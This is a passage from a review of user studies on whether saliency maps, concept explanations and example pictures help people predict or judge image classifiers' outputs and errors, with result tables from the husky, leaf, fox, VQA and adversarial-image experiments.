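The researchers trained the husky classifier on pictures whose backgrounds indicated the correct answer, and it learned to use the background instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped people significantly, and Grad-CAM raised their average accuracy by about 21 percentage points, to 82.5%. A rule like "snow means wolf" is easy to apply once people think of it, and they think of it immediately when a map highlights the snow.

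The leaf classifier distinguished two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. People cannot tell their leaves apart by shape, so they had to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. SmoothGrad raised average accuracy from 75% to 85%, a smaller gain than Grad-CAM's on the husky classifier, but there was less room for improvement. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both classifiers.

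It is less clear what people learned about the leaf model. If the model was usually right, someone who learned to tell the two families apart would also predict it well. People may have learned some botany from the maps, which showed where the leaves differ, but little about this network. That would be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that maps reveal a model's errors.

The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for the husky classifier but one of the two best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the model uses. A gradient map breaks a large area of snow into scattered dots, which makes it hard to see that the whole background matters. Grad-CAM shows the background as one patch but is too coarse to show a leaf vein. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits them well.

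For the foxes, the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and chose kit fox and red fox because the network often misclassified them. None of the six methods beat the baseline, so a general benefit is unlikely. But with about 30 people per group making 21 predictions each, a gain of five percentage points from a single method could have gone unnoticed.

The control group provides only weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. It scored slightly below the baseline on two classifiers and slightly above it on the third, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

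### Why the maps did not help with the foxes

Unfaithful maps, which do not show what drove the model's answers, do not seem to explain the fox result. A common test of faithfulness removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records how quickly the model's score falls. Colin and colleagues found nothing unusual about the fox maps on this test. Across the three classifiers, the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Two other measures of faithfulness were no better at predicting which maps would help.

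Faithfulness may still matter, because the six methods also produce maps that look very different, which could hide its effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied faithfulness alone. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves that contained either a peak or a valley at a random position among similar-looking wiggles. A heat map highlighted a stretch of the curve and, unlike in the earlier experiment, remained visible during the test. Depending on the group, this stretch overlapped with the relevant one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Average accuracy was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Large errors in a map therefore made it nearly useless, although the difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive.

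Complexity does not explain why the fox maps failed. An explanation can be faithful but too complicated to use, as a list of all a network's weights would be. Colin and colleagues measured the complexity of the maps by how well they compress as JPEG files, and the fox maps were no more complex than the others. Simpler maps were more useful for the husky classifier, but the leaf results were inconclusive.

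The researchers favour an explanation based on a known limitation of saliency maps, which show *where* the features a model uses are but not *what* they are. Both species of fox have ears, so knowing that the ears matter isn't enough to predict the model's answer. With the husky classifier, the location is nearly enough to identify the feature, because people can see that the highlighted background is snow or grass.

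To test this idea, the researchers cut out the regions that the maps highlighted and compared those from one category with those from the other, using a standard computer measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. Higher scores mean more similar regions. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Maps tended to be less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two categories looked more alike. The correlation between similarity and Utility is about −0.75 across the 18 combinations of method and classifier in the published tables.

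Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity. A strict threshold is hard to reconcile with their result for Integrated Gradients on the leaves. Its highlighted regions had a similarity of 0.411, slightly more than any method's regions on the foxes, but the maps still helped people significantly. Much of the overall correlation also comes from comparing the three classifiers, which differ in many other ways.

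One such difference is whether the model follows a rule that people could learn. The husky classifier does, because the researchers trained it on biased pictures. The errors of a network trained on 1,000 categories may have many unrelated causes, in which case no explanation of 15 pictures would help people much with the next one. The baseline group's results fit this possibility. Its accuracy on the foxes was 58.8% in both the first and last tests, while its accuracy on the other two classifiers improved by 7 to 9 points.

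The experiment by Baer and colleagues avoids this problem because the simulated AI followed a simple rule. Even a perfect heat map showed only where the peak or valley was, and participants had to work out that this feature mattered. Some did and predicted the AI very well, but others stayed near chance. A correct map and a simple rule are not always enough to make an AI predictable, which supports the idea that people need to know what feature the model uses as well as where that feature is.

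### Showing people what the model uses

If missing information about the features caused the failure, explanations that supply it should help. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, or concepts. The method shows people cropped pictures that strongly activate each concept, estimates how much the concept matters to the network's answer, and marks where it occurs in a given picture. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". An ordinary heat map did not reveal why, but CRAFT identified two influential concepts that looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

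The researchers tested CRAFT with the same three classifiers and procedure. They also tested ACE, an older method that finds concepts by grouping similar image segments, and a version of CRAFT that showed the concepts without marking where they occurred. CRAFT scored 1.53 on the husky classifier, where people predicted an average of 94% of the model's answers. It scored 1.15 on the leaves, barely more than the best saliency maps, and 0.87 on the foxes, lower than any of the six saliency methods.

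The baseline figures in this study are identical to those in the original experiment, so the new groups seem to have been compared with the earlier participants. Differences between the two sets of recruits could account for some of the gains, but are unlikely to explain all of the large improvement on the husky classifier.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (*VisionLogic*, 2025) repeated the comparison with 465 new participants. The team's own method selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the model's answer. It then blurs parts of the picture to find a region each feature depends on. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so the team used pictures of otters and beavers instead. Participants studied 5, 10 and 15 pictures before the three tests.

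| Study | Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves, or otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel, Picard and colleagues | ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues | CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues | CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Geng and colleagues | ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Geng and colleagues | CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
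| Geng and colleagues | VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic significantly improved people's predictions of the husky classifier. For otters and beavers, its score of 1.10 was significantly better than those of ACE and CRAFT, but not the baseline. It did not help with foxes. Geng and colleagues point out that earlier studies used statistical tests that assume normally distributed scores, without checking this assumption. Their own data violated it, so they used tests that do not require it.

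The largest discrepancy between the two studies is CRAFT's score on the husky classifier, which fell from 1.53 to 0.89. Geng and colleagues showed every method's explanations as boxes on the picture. This makes the comparison more even, but a box shows only where a concept is, so it may remove much of what CRAFT adds to a saliency map. The pictures and participants also differed, and the researchers were testing a rival method. Still, the benefit of concepts seems to depend heavily on how they are displayed.

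The new fox result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The baseline group correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers in the first test, compared with 59% in the original experiment, though both groups had studied only five pictures. The model's answers on the new pictures must have been much easier to predict, perhaps because fewer of them were wrong. The baseline averaged 86%, so even a perfect explanation could score only 1.17.

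Concepts therefore have not fixed the failure on the foxes. This counts against the idea that missing information about features was the only problem, but does not refute it. A concept method may find "fox ear" without finding the property of the ear that makes the model choose one species over the other, so people still would not know what the model uses. The fox model may also have no simple rule to find.

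### What this suggests for human-aligned models

None of these experiments compared a human-aligned model with an ordinary one, so any lesson for alignment is an inference. Saliency maps helped most when the model relied on the background, which people would not have used. They did not help when the two categories differed in small details of similar-looking regions. ClickMe players mostly painted the faces of animals, so a harmonized network's maps should highlight features like fox faces more than backgrounds like snow.

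If so, a model's errors could remain unexplained even when the model and people agree on which regions matter. A harmonized network should make fewer errors of the "snow means wolf" kind, which people can learn to predict from a map. The remaining errors would more often come from how the network uses the right region, and a saliency map shows little about that. But an aligned model would not necessarily be harder to predict overall, because removing errors caused by the background may make a model easier to predict even without maps.

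Fel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the fox result. He suggests that the model's strategy was too far from human reasoning for its maps to make sense. The husky result fits this suggestion poorly, because the maps worked best there even though the model used the background to identify the animal, which is hardly a human strategy. Fel's other hypothesis, that maps convey too little information, led to the work on concepts.

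The two views are compatible if predicting a model depends more on whether people can understand its strategy than on whether they would use it themselves. For example, people wouldn't identify a wolf by the snow, but they can easily understand that rule. The fox model relies on the same regions as people do, but it may use a property of the fur or ears that they have no word for. Consistent with this, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that networks that shared people's important regions did not have significantly more intelligible features. To help people predict the fox model, alignment might then have to change what the network represents within a region, which matching feature importance maps does not guarantee.

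The three classifiers differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle this. The four-group experiment proposed earlier could, if both networks classified the same two species of fox and the pictures included equal numbers of errors from each network. If the problem is that the model reasons too differently from people, the harmonized network's maps should raise people's accuracy more. If the problem is that the maps show only locations, neither network's maps should help much.

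## Experiments that show a saliency map at the moment of prediction

Tests that hide the maps measure what people have learned from them, but someone who is unsure about a classification would normally look at the map for that picture. Other experiments therefore keep the maps in view. In some, people predict which label a classifier will give. In others, they see the label and judge whether it is correct, which is a different skill. For example, someone who always expects the classifier to be right won't predict that it will call a husky a wolf, but if they see the label "wolf" under a picture of a husky, they can reject it without knowing anything about the classifier.

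In the experiments that included a group without maps, maps raised people's overall accuracy by at most six percentage points and lowered it by as much as ten. Maps that looked more human were not reliably more useful.

### Forecasting the label

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested output prediction with only two possible answers. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. The network missed the animal in four pictures and reported one that was not there in another four. Next to each picture, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. These participants could consult the maps throughout, but nobody saw a map of the picture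 they were predicting, since that could have revealed the answer.

Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a barely significant difference. Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. Based on the published averages, the maps seem to have helped almost entirely when the network was wrong. Participants' accuracy rose from about 30% to 44% on missed animals and from about 45% to 49% on false alarms, but stayed at about 79% on correct detections. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about individual types of outcome. Still, the pattern matches the result of Yang, Folke and Shafto, whose maps helped only when the model was wrong.

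The improvement on missed animals is surprising because a saliency map highlights only evidence for a label, so it is nearly blank when the network misses an animal. Perhaps participants learned from the other maps which features the network needed to detect an animal, and noticed when a new picture lacked them.

The maps changed people's beliefs about the network much more than their forecasts. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Parts that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, made up 84% of the features listed by people with maps and 55% of those listed by people without. Knowing that legs matter is of limited use to someone who cannot tell how far the network's score would fall without them. The network may also respond to the lighting or contrast of the whole picture, which a map cannot highlight.

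Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, also tested output prediction, but told participants in advance that the network was wrong. Participants saw a picture with its correct label, then chose the network's label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet categories. One group also saw five saliency maps of the picture, made with three different methods. In the first experiment, people without maps chose the network's label 81% of the time and people with maps 73%. The researchers then repeated the test with 200 new pictures and two separate groups of participants, 105 people in total:

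| Apparent cause of the error | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another category | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The network relied on the background or context | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The ImageNet label itself was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
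| All errors | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The overall drop was significant in both experiments, as were the drops for resemblance and for background. One reason may be that a map is most useful for warning people of an error, and these participants already knew the network was wrong. They had to work out which wrong label it had chosen, and a map that highlights the object adds little to the picture. Seeing five maps at once may also have confused people.

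The result for backgrounds is harder to explain, since maps had been most helpful with the husky classifier, which also relied on the background. The result is based on only 18 pictures. One plausible reason for the difference is that participants could learn the husky classifier's rule once and reuse it, whereas Shen and Huang's participants faced a new puzzle each time. In one picture, for example, the network had labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible.

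The results without maps somewhat support the alignment claim. When the network confused things that look alike, people guessed its wrong label 84% of the time, presumably by choosing the option that most resembled the picture. A network that made mostly errors of this kind should be easier to predict than one that often relied on the background. However, the random options made the task easy. Resemblance would have helped much less if all five options had been similar breeds of dog.

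### Judging a label that people can already see

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to judge whether a network's label was correct, not to predict its output. The 320 participants saw each picture with a ResNet-34's label and its confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a saliency map, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of a picture that best supports the network's label. A fourth group also saw a salient-object map, which marks the most prominent object and does not depend on the classifier. The last group also saw the three most similar training pictures from the category the network had chosen.

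Half the participants judged general ImageNet pictures and half judged pictures of dogs from 120 breeds. The network was right on half of the ordinary photographs. Participants' accuracy on these was:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 61% | 75% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 78% | 39% |
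| Extremal Perturbation | 87% | 60% | 79% | 32% |
| Salient-object map | 84% | 60% | 71% | 46% |
| Similar training pictures | 89% | 63% | 80% | 33% |

The saliency maps made little difference on ImageNet, but on dogs, Extremal Perturbation led people to accept more labels, especially wrong ones. Without maps, people accepted 75% of the correct labels and 58% of the wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. With Extremal Perturbation, they accepted 79% and 68%, a gap of about 12 points, so they were worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. Grad-CAM raised acceptance a little and left the gap unchanged. When Nguyen and colleagues included adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to fool the network, Extremal Perturbation significantly lowered overall accuracy on dogs, from 61.7% to 56.7%.

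Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps often covered a broad region of a dog's body without highlighting a feature that would identify the breed. Such a map fits the wrong breed as well as the right one, so the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto also implies that it would give little warning of an error.

Being more willing to accept labels does less harm when most of them are correct. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that on the usual mix of ImageNet pictures, most of which the network classifies correctly, people with heat maps would be 6 to 8 points more accurate than a rule that accepts any label above a fixed level of confidence. People who saw only the label and the confidence would already be 4 points more accurate than the rule. The gain with the salient-object map was in the same range as with the two saliency maps, so the rest of the gain need not have come from insight into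 the network. On the usual mix of dog pictures, people with heat maps did worse than the rule.

In experiments by Yang, Folke and Shafto, maps instead made people more doubtful. Romy Müller reviewed 68 user studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* and found a similar contrast. When people had to predict or evaluate an AI system, maps usually helped only if the system was wrong. When people used the system to classify images themselves, maps helped only if it was right. In one medical study, maps led physicians to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients. One possible reason for the contrast is that people treat the map as an argument for the label when they already know it, but as a clue when they have to guess it.

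In Müller's review, 47 studies compared saliency maps with no maps. In at least one condition, 55% of these studies reported a benefit, 30% a harm and 70% no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies reported several outcomes, and they do not measure the size of the effects.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure over-belief more directly. It ran 19 small studies, with 950 participants in total, on saliency maps and other explanations. In one task, participants saw a picture and a map and judged whether the model's answer was correct, without seeing the answer. This kept them from relying on their own knowledge of birds or everyday objects. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72% of the model's correct answers and 67% of its wrong ones. For everyday objects, they believed 71% and 55%.

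Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already assumes. But their task had no group without maps, because such a group would have had nothing to judge. Alqaraawi's participants saw no map of the picture in question and still expected the network to be right 67% of the time, so the figures in *HIVE* could reflect general optimism about AI. Nguyen and colleagues did have a comparison group, so they provide better evidence that maps themselves can cause over-belief. In their study, saliency maps increased acceptance of wrong labels by at most 9 points, for Extremal Perturbation on dogs.

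People also valued explanations more than these results would justify. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### When the maps reveal the answer

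Another task in *HIVE* comes close to measuring how often saliency maps reveal the model's answer. Participants saw one picture with four maps, each showing the evidence for a different category. They chose the category they thought the model had selected, which is output prediction, and the one they thought was correct. The categories' names were hidden, so participants had to go by how each map looked on the picture. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

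| Maps and pictures | Found the model's answer when it was right | Found the model's answer when it was wrong | Found the correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 69% | 54% | 26% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 48% | 36% | 30% |
| BagNet, birds | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 47% | 34% | 26% |

For Grad-CAM on birds, when the model was wrong, participants could identify its answer from the look of the map more than half the time, without knowing which species it was. Yet they did no better than chance at finding the correct species in these cases, so they could not tell that the model's answer was wrong.

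The BagNet network scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores for each category. It predicts the category with the highest total, which has the reddest map in the study's colour scheme. Someone who always recognized the reddest of the four maps would therefore identify the model's prediction every time. Participants identified it only about half the time when the prediction was correct, and about a third of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the four maps look too similar for people to distinguish them reliably.

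Leakage is probably a smaller problem when people see maps only for the model's actual answer, since they can't compare them with maps for other categories. Shen and Huang's participants saw only maps of this kind, and the maps made them worse at finding the answer. But none of these experiments included a control map that encoded only the answer, so when a map does help, we can't tell whether it gave people insight into the model or just leaked the answer.

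A researcher can show a map during prediction without leakage by asking about something the map does not show. Alqaraawi and colleagues did this by showing maps of other pictures. In the user study for *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), participants studied an explanation of a picture and then predicted how the classifier would respond to new combinations of patches from that picture. This is close to Hase and Bansal's counterfactual simulation. To predict well, people have to work out how the classifier's answer depends on what is visible, not just recognize the answer it has already given.

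### Whether more human-looking maps are more useful

If human-looking maps are easier to use, people should do better with maps that overlap more with what people mark. Researchers usually measure this overlap using a box that someone drew around the object. The box is cruder than a ClickMe map because it gives equal weight to a fox's ear and back.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with participants' accuracy. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest-scoring point lies inside the human box. Intersection over union is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area they cover. Weakly supervised localization counts a map as correct if a box drawn around its highlighted region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human box. The correlations with accuracy were only 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12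 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed most of the object.

These weak correlations are inconclusive. Only about two people judged each picture with a given kind of map, so the accuracy measured for each picture was very noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The analysis also covered only pictures that the network had classified correctly, where people were accurate whenever they accepted the network's label. A map that made people accept every label would therefore look helpful, and the correlations would not show whether it reduced accuracy on the network's errors.

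Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between overlap with the object and people's confidence in the model's answer. People also did slightly worse at the four-map task on ImageNet when they knew the correct label. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led participants to favour maps that covered the named object, although the model's choice did not depend on that.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a more favourable result. They tested how well 166 graduates in information and communication technology could predict a model's failures. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, participants saw three pictures with saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of pictures in that category a ResNet-50 would classify correctly, and said which of six further pictures it would get right. Each participant saw maps from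 only one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (which mostly highlights edges) or LIME (which highlights whole segments of a picture).

| Maps | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong forecasts for the six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

People shown Grad-CAM maps did significantly better than those shown LIME maps on both measures, and better than those shown guided backpropagation maps at estimating accuracy. But the experiment had no group without maps, so any of the three could have been useless or harmful. If the six pictures were typical, someone who always expected ResNet-50 to be right would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, less often than any of the groups.

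For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people estimated a category's accuracy better when more of the highlighting fell inside the human box. Each extra tenth of the highlighting inside the box went with an estimate 1.4 to 1.8 points closer to the truth. LIME showed no significant relation. This is the clearest sign in these studies that human-looking maps might help, but it comes from only 12 categories, which differ in many other ways. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, which makes chance patterns look more certain than they are. In the same analysis, people also did better for two of the methods when the maps changed more in response to slight changes in the picture. Kares and colleagues had expected the opposite, and a chance difference between categories could explain that result too.

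Experiments that vary the maps directly could avoid some of these problems. According to Müller's review, several experiments compared ordinary maps with maps that highlighted regions people consider irrelevant, and the difference had surprisingly little effect on performance. In one experiment, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The review also found that maps were most consistently useful for detecting bias. In the husky classifier example, the map helps because it looks unlike one a person would draw.

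A human-looking map is also unreliable evidence of a human-like model. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes two ways a map can mislead people. They may accept a map that highlights the object, because it matches what they expected, even though the network relied on something else. They may also wrongly blame the network if it used the object but the map highlights something else. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed that some methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. They compare these methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. Such a method could produce human-looking maps for every network.

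The studies of overlap therefore provide little evidence about harmonization, which changes the network rather than the method for drawing maps. They compared different maps of ordinary networks, so a map might have matched the human box because of the network, the method or just a large object in the middle of the picture. The four-group experiment proposed earlier would avoid this problem if researchers drew both networks' maps with the same method. The results on dogs suggest that errors between similar categories would be the hardest test.

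## Experiments on predicting a model from examples and experience

Someone who works with a classifier every day finds out which of its answers were wrong and comes to expect certain mistakes. They can learn this without saliency maps, and the model doesn't have to resemble a person, as long as its behaviour is regular enough to learn. In one experiment, practice on 50 pictures more than doubled people's accuracy at predicting a model's exact answers, while explanations added no measurable benefit. In another, people who practised with a different model still did worse than if they had always expected it to be right.

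### Learning the habits of a question-answering model

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question in ordinary language about a picture. The model dated from 2016 and chose its answers from a list of 1,000. When asked the colour of a small object, it might give the dominant colour of the whole picture, even if the object wasn't there. It often relied on only the first few words of a question, and it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

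The study had 280 participants. Some did failure prediction and others did output prediction, picking the model's exact answer from the list of 1,000. Each participant saw 100 pictures, all paired with the same question, such as "What room is this?" The first 50 were for practice and the other 50 were the test. During practice, some participants learned after each prediction whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test.

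| | Failure prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always expecting a correct answer | 58% | – |
| Always giving the model's most common answer to that question | – | 31% |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback | 76% | 51% |

The output task used random pictures, and earlier research had found that about 79% of random pairings of a question and a picture make no sense. For example, a participant might have to predict the model's answer to "What color is the umbrella?" for a picture with no umbrella. Belief projection helps little in these cases because people have no answer of their own to project.

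Some of the 30-point gain in output prediction required little insight. A participant who noticed the model's most common answer and kept repeating it would have scored about 31%. Those with feedback reached 51%, so they must also have learned how the answers varied with the picture. They discovered that the model answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of clock times, and they learned which kinds of picture led to which answer. They also realized that the model couldn't count well and based its answers to "How many people are there?" on the general layout of the scene.

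The 13-point gain in failure prediction is harder to interpret. If the model got a participant's question wrong most of the time, the participant would soon learn this from feedback and could do well by always predicting failure. People may therefore have learned less about which pictures the model fails on than the gain suggests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report how well always predicting failure would have worked.

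Other participants also saw one of three explanations before each forecast. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The second showed the parts of the picture and the words of the question that the model gave most weight to, and the third was a Grad-CAM map. None of them significantly changed performance on either task. Showing explanations only during practice didn't help significantly, and neither did showing them only during the test to people who had received no feedback.

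With 280 people spread over at least ten groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the benefit of feedback. The maps did seem to contain some useful information. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and features of the picture. However, these networks learned from far more than 50 cases. One participant who had both feedback and explanations remarked that the model could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong. The same limitation may explain why saliency maps failed on the two species of fox.

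### Learning what a model is good at

People may find it easier to learn which kinds of question a model handles well than to predict its answer to a particular question. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, tested this with two question-answering models. Participants saw 25 blocks of four pictures. Each block had one question about an action, one about an attribute such as colour, one about an object and one about a count. After every block, participants ranked the four types of question by how well the model seemed to handle them. Everyone saw the model's five most likely answers and their probabilities, and half also saw a map of the model's attention to the picture.

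Both models were best at actions, followed by attributes, objects and counting. Alipour and colleagues correlated participants' rankings with this order:

| Model | Final correlation without maps | Final correlation with maps |
|---|---|---|
| SVQA, the older design | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SOBERT, the newer design | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The difference was highly significant for SOBERT but not for SVQA. SOBERT's maps covered the objects a question was about, while SVQA's were more scattered, so the result could mean more human-looking maps are more useful. But each group had only ten people. The SOBERT group without maps also did worse than the SVQA group without maps, although the correct ranking was the same, so part of SOBERT's large gain may reflect an unusually weak comparison group.

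This result is compatible with the one from 2018, because someone can know that a model is bad at counting without knowing which pictures it will miscount. Participants also saw the model's answers before they ranked its performance, so they were summarizing what they had seen, with some help from the maps, rather than predicting.

### Showing similar pictures

Another way to explain a classifier is to show pictures that it treats as similar. The network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its features. Two pictures with similar lists are neighbours, and the classifier will often give them the same label. A person who sees a picture's neighbours may therefore guess the classifier's label for it without knowing what the features mean.

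Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested this with a classifier that decided whether pictures were about baseball. Most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. The classifier used 4,096 features from a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers compressed these features into a two-dimensional map of all the pictures and used the four pictures closest to the target as its neighbours.

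The 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label and then found out what it was. One group saw only the target picture throughout, while the other also saw the target's four neighbours in the second and third blocks. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

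| Correct forecasts out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| With neighbours from the second block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Showing people neighbours raised their accuracy by 7.5 percentage points in the last block, a highly significant difference. Even so, they barely did better than the simple rule, and people who relied on feedback alone never matched it. Participants foresaw some of the classifier's errors but also expected errors that didn't happen. One participant said, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Some of the more successful participants found a pattern, for example that the field and the uniforms affected the classifier's output more than bats and gloves did.

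Participants evidently used the neighbours in their forecasts. They did better than the other group when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did. The researchers had deliberately picked many targets whose neighbours belonged to a different class from the target. In ordinary use, the neighbours would more often belong to the same class as the target, so they would add less to what people could already see.

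The neighbours also affected people's own labels for the pictures. In the first block, participants in the neighbour group labelled 98.9% of the targets correctly. Once they saw neighbours, they labelled 92.4% and then 93.4% correctly, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, only 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the correct label, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the machine did. Some participants may instead have mixed up the two questions, which they answered one after the other. In either case, this is a serious drawback if people are predicting a classifier to catch its errors, because they need a sound label of their own to compare with the classifier's.

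### Which examples to show

The closest neighbours are not always the most useful. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, developed a method that shows typical members of the category the model has chosen. For each category *c*, it computes a typical image, $P_c$, by taking the median of every pixel over the training images. It then scores each training image *N* by how far it differs from the typical image in the regions that matter:

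$$L = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| M^i \odot (N - P_c) \right\|_2^2$$

Each mask $M^i$ is 1 inside one important region and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it (⊙) excludes the rest of the image. The researchers used seven masks per category and set the constant ρ to 1. They chose the masks by finding regions that often mattered to the model's answers on individual images, then keeping those that mattered across the whole category. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

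Ford and Keane tested the method on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants. The 98 participants saw 36 digits, half of which the model had misclassified, each with three examples. One group saw examples chosen by the new method, and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours. The first group judged the model's answers correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the second. The improvement came mainly from the model's wrong answers, which the first group rated as less correct on a five-point scale (2.49 compared with 2.83). The two groups rated its right answers almost the same.

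A likely reason is that ordinary neighbours resemble the misread digit, which makes the mistake look reasonable, while typical examples show what the category normally looks like, which makes the mismatch easier to see. But participants were judging an existing answer rather than predicting one. The examples all came from the category the model had chosen, so they would give the answer away in a prediction task. Since both groups saw examples, the study cannot show how much better either kind is than no examples.

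Examples can also teach people about the categories instead of the model. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, well-chosen example pictures helped people more than random ones when the model was right, but not significantly more when it was wrong. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier. Someone who learns to tell the breeds apart will be better at predicting a model's correct answers, but not necessarily its errors.

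Folke and colleagues tested saliency maps and examples on the same pictures. Maps did more than examples to reveal the model's errors, and showing both was no better than showing maps alone. When the model was right, each type of explanation lowered people's accuracy, from about 97% to 88% with examples and to 95% with maps.

### Guessing the labels of images made to fool a network

These experiments all gave people pictures, feedback or examples to learn from. Zhou and Firestone instead tested what people can predict with almost no preparation, even when a network's answer seems absurd. They told participants only that a machine could name what was in a picture and sometimes gave surprising answers. Participants then guessed its answers to images that other researchers had designed to fool it. The first experiment used synthetic images, and later ones added patterns like television static,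 slightly altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch and 3D objects with misleading textures.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers recalculated the results as average agreement in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*:

| Images and options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
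|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Synthetic images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Synthetic images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Synthetic images, 48 labels, giving one's own label | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, choosing among eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
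| 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

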